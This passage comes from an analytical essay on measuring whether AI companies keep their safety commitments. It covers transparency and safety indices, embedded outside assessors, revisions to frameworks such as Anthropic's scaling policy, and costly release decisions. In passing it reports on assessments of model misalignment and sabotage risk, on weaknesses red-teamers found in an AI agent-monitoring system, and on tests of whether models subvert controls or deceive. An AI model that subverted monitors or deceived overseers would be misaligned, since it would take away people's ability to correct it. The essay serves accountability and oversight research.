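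Missing information is as much of a problem here as it was for the White House scores. The institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Its survey adds facts that no public document contains, but in the introduction to the *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute invited each company to "showcase" its practices, and companies probably do. xAI did not return the latest survey, for the first time since the index began. That could account for part of its fall, although reviewers also had plenty of public evidence against it, including reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of minors. Because companies disclose so little about the security of model weights, the institute left the subject out, whereas Wang and colleagues gave most companies a zero on it. Leaving it out seems the better choice for an index meant to compare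 companies.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A less worried panel would probably have given every company higher grades. It is less clear that the panel would have ranked the companies differently, since pessimism about AI gives a reviewer no particular reason to prefer Anthropic to Google.

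Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, arguing that their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection is fair for one indicator, which covers preventing users from removing a model's safeguards by further training. A company can hardly prevent that once it has released the weights. But Mistral got an F in five of the six domains, including governance, and open weights don't stop a company from publishing a whistleblowing policy. The institute publishes the evidence it gave to the panel, so anyone who distrusts the reviewers can grade the companies again.

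### An index that adds up points

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model, such as the wages they pay for data labour. A company's score is the number of points it earns, not a panel's overall impression. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), reports an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues reported the first average, 37, in October 2023.

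| Edition | Companies | Average score | Indicators | Who prepared the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Original | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 |

The three averages come from different procedures, so their rise and fall may not mean that companies became more open and then less. In 2024 the companies filed reports on themselves, often disclosing information for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues found that this new information covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which is most of the 21-point rise. For 2025 the researchers revised the indicators for the first time, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *A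 comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that none of those three filed a report, so the researchers had to rely on what they could find.

Individual companies make a better comparison. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Meta filed its own report in both years, so its fall is fairly good evidence that it became less open, although the revised indicators may account for some of it. Mistral didn't file a report in 2025, so some of its fall may come from the loss of answers that only Mistral could give.

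The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could describe careless practices in full and score well. Its results still matter for every method that relies on public evidence, because when companies publish less, they will tend to score lower on a checklist or with an expert panel even if their conduct has not changed.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies that sell only to other businesses are far more open than the rest. On average, they earned around five times as many points on the "upstream" questions, which cover what goes into building a model. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, in which case the pursuit of revenue pushes some companies towards disclosure.

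### What assessors see from inside

The safety index's reviewers complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit". But by the June cut-off, METR's *Updates* already listed three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the documents in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even for the first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shown METR drafts that included redacted passages. These reviews assessed the company's argument, whereas an auditor would normally also check the records behind it.

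In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, the reviewers said they did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases that estimate on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about, partly by monitoring how its staff use the models.

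In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October after reading the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

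No outside scorer could have reached that last judgement. Earlier, silence about model weights seemed to suggest that public evidence understates what labs do, but here the published evidence was too favourable. This is one case, and readers cannot check it because the examples remain private. Still, it means that a score based on public documents may be too high as well as too low.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a second comparison of public and private texts, from November, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The public report said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied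 a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence accurately summarized the best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2.

This matters for promises because safety frameworks rely on thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who accepted the company's public wording would have had no reason to ask whether that threshold applied.

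Companies sometimes reveal such problems themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. The gap led the company to revise an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A scorer who checks only whether a lab has announced a safeguard will miss a gap like this and record the promise as kept. How far the gap counts against the promise depends on how much use went unfiltered. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it, and scorers who penalize companies for such disclosures will discourage them.

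Assessors with access can also attack a safeguard to see whether it works. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

### The terms of access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", according to a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's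 offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

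| Arrangement | What assessors can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR team inside Anthropic | Employee-like access | METR publishes without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope, on site | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

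These arrangements are also promises that someone can score. Anthropic started giving METR the promised kind of access within about a month. OpenAI's pilot looks like a partial success at best. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that it appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz thought that plausible. The pilot could therefore meet this looser commitment but not Altman's stricter one, though OpenAI may still expand it.

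The case for wide access is strongest for promises about what happens before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late to catch problems during training or internal use, and cannot show whether a company's monitoring covers everywhere it runs the model. An assessor working inside the company can look for those problems and check what the monitoring covers.

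METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an assessor may tell the public under the new terms. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

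Under such terms METR can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise, even if Anthropic disagrees, but it may have to do so without showing why, leaving readers to trust METR. Anthropic's reason for the redactions doesn't help readers judge them, because a secret that would help rivals catch up is valuable to the company and might also be dangerous to release. Outsiders can't tell whether a redaction was made for safety or for profit.

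OpenAI's assessors face a narrower limit. Apollo can report whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, and Transluce can report whether the company's tests capture deception, but neither's remit covers whether executives followed the company's safety framework when they approved a release. The safety index's reviewers worried about this because OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell whether it found no problem or could not investigate.

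Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. A month before the company published its terms, Gyges argued that METR had too few staff for the job, that its staff were too close to the labs socially, and that any authority it had would last only as long as Anthropic allowed.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its record of published disagreement with Anthropic suggests that those ties have not made it timid, but the concern about its limited authority remains. Amodei compared the arrangement to supervisors working inside banks, although a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR can report that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but nothing in the published terms lets it delay a release.

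## Comparing successive versions of the promises

A lab can close the gap between its promises and its conduct by rewriting the promises, so measuring the gap requires comparing old and new versions. The Midas Project keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies. Its report *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* finds that when a safety commitment conflicts with shipping a model, companies seem to put the release first. A log like this provides good examples, but it can't be used to calculate how often promises change because it leaves out those that stayed the same. Zhu (2026) calculated rates of change in *Silent Revision* by coding 710 commitments across twelve revisions at seven companies.

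### Matching the texts

Zhu first tried to collect every public version of the twelve published safety frameworks, and anything each company wrote about its revisions. Fourteen files came from the Internet Archive, and Zhu could not retrieve three versions known to exist. In nine cases a company had published changed text at the same web address or under the same version number, and two of those changes altered a commitment. Saving dated copies would therefore help anyone who plans to hold a lab to its commitments.

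Zhu then compared the texts clause by clause, looking for each of the older version's commitments in the newer one and recording whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also searched the newer version for commitments with no predecessor. A change counted only if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose, or what followed from a test result. Changing "must" to "may" weakens a commitment, as does dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Dropping an item introduced by "for example" does not, because the rule still applies without its examples.

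It is also useful to label a promise "newly conditional" if it now depends on what somebody else does, and "clearer" if the company has made the same promise in more exact words. Under Zhu's rules, a new condition would normally count as a weakening, and a clarification as no change.

Ideally two people code every clause separately, but Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic's model Claude did the first pass, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with Zhu was 0.92 on the direction of a change, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Using Anthropic's models to code its own promises is also awkward, though the results show no obvious favouritism. By Zhu's counts, 88% of the changes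 to Anthropic's existing commitments were weakenings, against 67% at the other companies.

Finally, the researcher compares the dates of the revisions with those of launches, contracts, elections and new laws. A revision made shortly before a rule would have taken effect deserves a closer look, although the timing alone cannot show why the company made it.

### The pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to examine because the company has published nine versions. The first, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to scale up models outpaced its ability to put the matching safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*,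 its response to the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy, which it said it was adopting unilaterally.

In a footnote to this version, Anthropic wrote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat a catastrophic risk as acceptable in its own models because other companies' models posed the same risk. It allowed itself one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as it could.

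Williams and Freund trace the broader competitor clause to version 2.0, in October 2024. Its wording is in a footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Under the clause, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic had rejected similar reasoning in its 2023 footnote. The pause pledge had therefore been conditional for sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it, though few people seem to have noticed.

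| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever it could not meet the safeguards for a model's level | None, outside an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Until the required safeguards, or interim ones giving the same assurance, were in place | Anthropic might lower the requirements if a rival ignored them |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | If it had a clear lead, or if every leading rival could make a strong case for safety | One careless rival near the front removes the duty to delay |
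| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0; in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic made two smaller edits to its policy in the two months before it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The 2023 policy had committed it to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 31 March, explaining that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse through jailbreaks was more likely. Anthropic may have been loosening its rules just before they applied, but companies also find badly drafted rules when they prepare to apply them, and Anthropic published reasons for both changes.

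Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves, became recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when all competitors at that level can argue strongly that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither requirement applies in a close race if at least one competitor cannot make that argument.

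Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

Anthropic added three things in exchange. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic says that these are "not hard commitments", but that it will grade its own progress and try not to make a goal easier merely because it cannot meet it. In April 2026, it reported that it had met two of the goals by finishing an internal report on data retention and launching some ambitious security research projects, though launching a project is only a modest test of the roadmap.

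The Risk Reports are a more substantial addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of its public models and its riskier internal ones, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If the argument depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company, must both approve it. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. It has also sought reviews voluntarily, and METR's published disagreements with Anthropic's risk estimates came from those reviews.

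Anthropic has therefore replaced some restraint with disclosure. The disclosure is real, but Anthropic could report an unacceptably high risk in a Risk Report and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that this would provoke the same reaction as breaking the pause pledge would have.

Anthropic also fell short of its own rules when it announced version 3.0. In version 2.2 it had promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. In the two-sentence changelog entry for 3.0, it calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision and found no hint of 27 of them in Anthropic's account. One of the 27 was the end of a commitment to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only ability on the list had been help with sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic published a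 redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five other revisions but not for this one, its largest.

Later revisions strengthened some promises and weakened others. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, which Anthropic describes as a clarification. Version 3.2 strengthened the promises by letting the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose, at a high level, when it redacts a public report. But it also reduced who is guaranteed access to the fully unredacted reports, from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees.

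Version 3.4 also shows how hard the coding can be. Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much. Its reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend does not. A coder could classify the change as a clarification or a weakening. If I had to choose, I would lean towards weakening, because the new wording excludes a case that the old wording could have covered.

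### Revisions at the other labs

Anthropic's revisions fit a wider pattern. The table gives Zhu's counts for the main revisions, with removed and relocated commitments counted as weaker.

| Revision | Weaker | Stronger | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
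| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| All twelve revisions | 230 | 77 | 173 |

Zhu found that when companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it three times out of four. This headline figure excludes new commitments. If those are counted as strengthenings, 250 changes strengthened the promises and 230 weakened them. Neither figure is a good measure of the effect on safety, because both count the loss of a pause pledge the same as the loss of a minor reporting duty.

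Meta's 2026 revision and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 are the clearest cases of a framework getting stronger on these counts. However, Google DeepMind also made one threshold less precise. The threshold had been a substantial acceleration in AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Google DeepMind later replaced the number and the dates with "historical rates", while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

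Stelling and colleagues found that, between February and August 2025, xAI removed a commitment to have outside testers attack its safeguards. In the later text, xAI says only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions.

Even when a company explains a revision, its explanation often doesn't make clear what changed. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the changes, they would not. In about half of those cases the company had mentioned the general type of commitment, and in the rest it had mentioned nothing relevant. The accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. OpenAI, for example, had promised to keep enabling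 external research and government access. Version 2 made this discretionary, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the change.

Zhu does not infer that companies hide bad news on purpose, since changelog writers may simply be proud of what they added. New laws do not solve the problem. California requires a justification for any material change, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy both without listing every commitment it altered. Zhu proposes that regulators require such a list, with the direction of each change.

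### Competitor clauses

In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a competitor clause, which allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, whose institute publishes the AI Safety Index.

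These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which set no minimum level of safeguards. Outsiders can also check the promise to announce any adjustment, but the company itself judges whether the other conditions hold.

Google DeepMind used looser wording in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework included a comparison in the threshold itself, which a researcher who searched only for the word "competitor" would miss. A model reached the most serious level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so an ability already available elsewhere might not count.

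### Weapons and military use

The best-known reversals concern rules much older than the safety frameworks. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies, which bind its customers, banned weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed the military ban but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. After journalists noticed the change, the company said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on systems to counter drones.

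OpenAI's new rule was similar to Google's 2018 position, which ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. In February 2025 Google abandoned that position and removed its whole list of applications it would not pursue. It promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights instead. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security.

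In coding terms, OpenAI narrowed a prohibition and Google replaced one with a general standard. Google's change makes compliance much harder to check. Anyone who learned of a weapons contract could have compared it with the 2018 list, but deciding whether a contract respects international law requires legal expertise and much secret information.

Google made its change two weeks after a new US administration took office, and Anthropic published version 3.0 during its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The timing alone does not establish whether competition or politics caused these revisions.

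### The labs' reasons and the critics' answer

There is a serious argument for relaxing a promise when rivals ignore it. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will still build the dangerous models. The careful developer also falls behind, and loses the ability to study the most capable models and to influence policy. On this view, a unilateral pause could leave everyone less safe, so a company that cares about the total risk should not promise one.

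Anthropic also found that its thresholds did not work as it had hoped, because the policy relied on tests to show when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic reports that its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A company that paused on evidence like this would have trouble persuading others to pause too.

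Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it chose to rewrite the policy openly rather than define its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with them easily. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered a very costly pause.

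Critics respond that a competitor clause releases a company from its promise when the promise is most needed, which is when a rival rushes ahead. If every lab were careful, there would be little market pressure to cut corners and little need for a pledge. Anthropic made much the same point in 2023, when it refused to count rivals' models as an excuse.

One company's use of its clause can also trigger another's. If one company releases a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, a second may relax its rules while staying somewhat safer than the first, as OpenAI's clause requires. A third can then cite two rivals with weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own. If it does, all three may have kept their promises while becoming less careful.

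The critics' argument is strongest against clauses that only loosen Anthropic's commitments. Version 3.0 also contains conditions that tighten them, since Anthropic must match its competitors if they are all demonstrably careful. This could help cautious labs trust one another. But the condition would require strong evidence about every leading competitor, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies.

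The labs' reasons also explain only some of their changes. A collective action problem may justify dropping an unconditional pause, but it does not explain why a changelog should omit dozens of smaller changes. It also does not rule out less demanding promises that Anthropic could keep on its own. Williams and Freund suggest that it commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

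### Changed words and changed conduct

Comparing versions of a policy cannot establish whether a lab behaves differently. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 lowered none of Anthropic's existing safeguards. Most of what Anthropic gave up concerned models it had not yet built, so the 56 weaker commitments do not amount to 56 cuts in safety work. A lab's behavior can also change when its policy does not. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests does not appear in any version of its policy.

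Companies sometimes disclose that they missed a commitment before changing it. When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the original. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage arguably required. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and Anthropic had not designed the tests in one area to provide the promised safety margin. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps more systematically, and to the other three by changing the policy. It extended the testing deadline from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That may well be right, but a scorer who started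 with version 2.0 would not see that Anthropic had missed the earlier deadline.

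## Watching decisions where keeping a promise costs money

Writing or rewriting a promise takes a lab some staff time, but holding back a finished model can lose it customers and a lead over its rivals. Decisions where keeping a commitment means losing revenue, time, computing power or a lead are therefore stronger evidence of what a lab will do than anything it publishes.

Suppose every lab that takes its promises seriously publishes a safety framework, and so do nine in ten of the labs that don't, because it looks responsible. A serious lab is then only 1.1 times as likely as an unserious one to have a framework, so having one is weak evidence that a lab is serious. Suppose also that a serious lab would hold back a dangerous model six times out of ten, and an unserious lab one time in ten. Holding a model back is much stronger evidence, because a serious lab is six times as likely to do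 it. But if a chip shortage would have led the unserious lab to hold back in three more cases out of ten, and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 1.5. Anyone judging a case therefore has to spend most of their effort on rival explanations like the shortage.

A usable case meets three conditions.

- The lab made the promise before the decision. A principle that it announces afterwards may only describe a choice it made for other reasons.
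- Keeping the promise had a price that somebody can estimate, at least roughly.
- Outsiders can observe the outcome, such as whether the model came out, the contract ended or the chips arrived.

The burden of keeping a promise also matters when a lab breaks it. Breaking a promise that would have cost billions to keep shows that the lab's commitment had a limit, but a lab that breaks one that would have taken a few days' work probably never gave it much weight.

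### Computing power, testing time and late reports

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Keeping the promise meant giving the team chips that OpenAI could have used for other work. In May 2024 Fortune magazine reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. One of the team's two heads said when he resigned that it had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

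Altman replied at the time that the company had a lot more to do on safety. That August he said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as the pledge of the previous July, but that pledge was for one team working on one long-term problem. The new wording was broader and could include the filters on a product already on sale.

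The industry-wide chip shortage in those months doesn't excuse OpenAI much, because scarcity gave the pledge its value. A better defence is that the pledge had a four-year schedule, running until July 2027, and never fixed how much the team should get in the first year. But the team no longer exists, so OpenAI cannot give it the rest. Without published figures for either version of the promise, outsiders have only the accounts of people who were there.

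More testing would have delayed the launch of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of the model through in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

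OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test models before release, and it did test this one. The White House text set no minimum time, so a week may have been enough to comply. It may even have been enough to find the main dangers if the model was not much more capable than the previous one. The whistleblower's complaint about the order of events is more serious. If OpenAI had effectively fixed the launch date before the results came in, the tests could not easily have changed the decision. One insider's account is not enough to establish that this happened, but whether the date was fixed before the results is the right thing to check in any similar case.

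In 2025, the complaints were about missing safety documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report. Both companies had promised the White House that they would publish a report, including safety tests, on each significant new model the commitments covered, but the commitments set no deadline. Google said the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate report.

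OpenAI's rule differs from the one in the July 2023 commitments, though it sounds reasonable. GPT-4.1 was powerful enough to be covered by those commitments. Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who described safety reports as the industry's main tool for transparency. He also pointed out that each company decides whether and when to publish one.

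If the companies had finished their tests, keeping this promise would have taken little more than writing up the results. These cases are therefore better evidence of the low priority the companies gave the reports than of how labs behave under heavy pressure. If the tests were unfinished, that was a more serious problem than a late report, and nobody outside the companies could have known about it until a report appeared.

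### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The company's terms ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. At the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could discourage military contractors from using its models. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits.

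Anthropic's case meets all three conditions better than most. The company had set its limits before the dispute, the government said in advance what keeping them would cost, and the result was public. The dispute also wasn't resolved quickly. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) mentions that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, on 3 September.

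The supply-chain label put far more money at risk than the loss of the contract did, because it could affect customers who had nothing to do with the disagreement. The contract was worth at most $200 million, which is about one day's revenue at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, although the company was much smaller in February.

A government order cannot explain the refusal, since the government wanted the opposite. Liability might explain part of it. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and a company that believes this has a selfish reason to refuse that use. Publicity is another possible motive, as Anthropic's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart within days. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused, and there are cheaper ways to get good publicity than a public fight with the Pentagon.

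Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same month. A lab can evidently lose money to keep one promise while dropping another, so a costly decision is good evidence about the promise involved but weaker evidence about the lab's other promises.

### The months without Mythos

In October 2026 Amodei published a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his account of the best-known one. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February. Their hacking ability worried the company, so it gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It made the models generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

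Outsiders can only estimate that lead roughly. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If reaching that level took eight months from February, the four months of restricted access used up about half of Anthropic's lead over GLM-5.3. The leading American labs were probably closer behind, so the restriction would have used up a larger share of Anthropic's lead over them.

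It is harder to say which promise Anthropic was keeping. Version 3.0 of its policy, also from February, dropped its commitment to list cyberattacks as an ability that might need stronger safeguards. By Amodei's account, Anthropic first had models that made this commitment urgent in the same month. Anthropic then acted more cautiously than the policy seems to have required, which reflects well on the people who made the decision but is poor evidence that written promises determine what the company does.

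A shortage of computing power is the most plausible rival explanation. Large models are expensive to run, and a lab short of chips might prefer to delay selling one widely. The release would come when the safeguards were ready if Amodei's explanation is right, or when new chips arrived if a shortage caused the delay. Someone with Anthropic's internal records could check whether the safeguards or the chips came first. Concern about liability could also have played a part, because a widely sold tool for breaking into computers would have attracted lawsuits.

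A lab also loses less by delaying a release than by delaying development. Its staff can keep using the model for research, so the lab gives up sales but keeps its technical lead, or even extends it.

### Two delays at OpenAI

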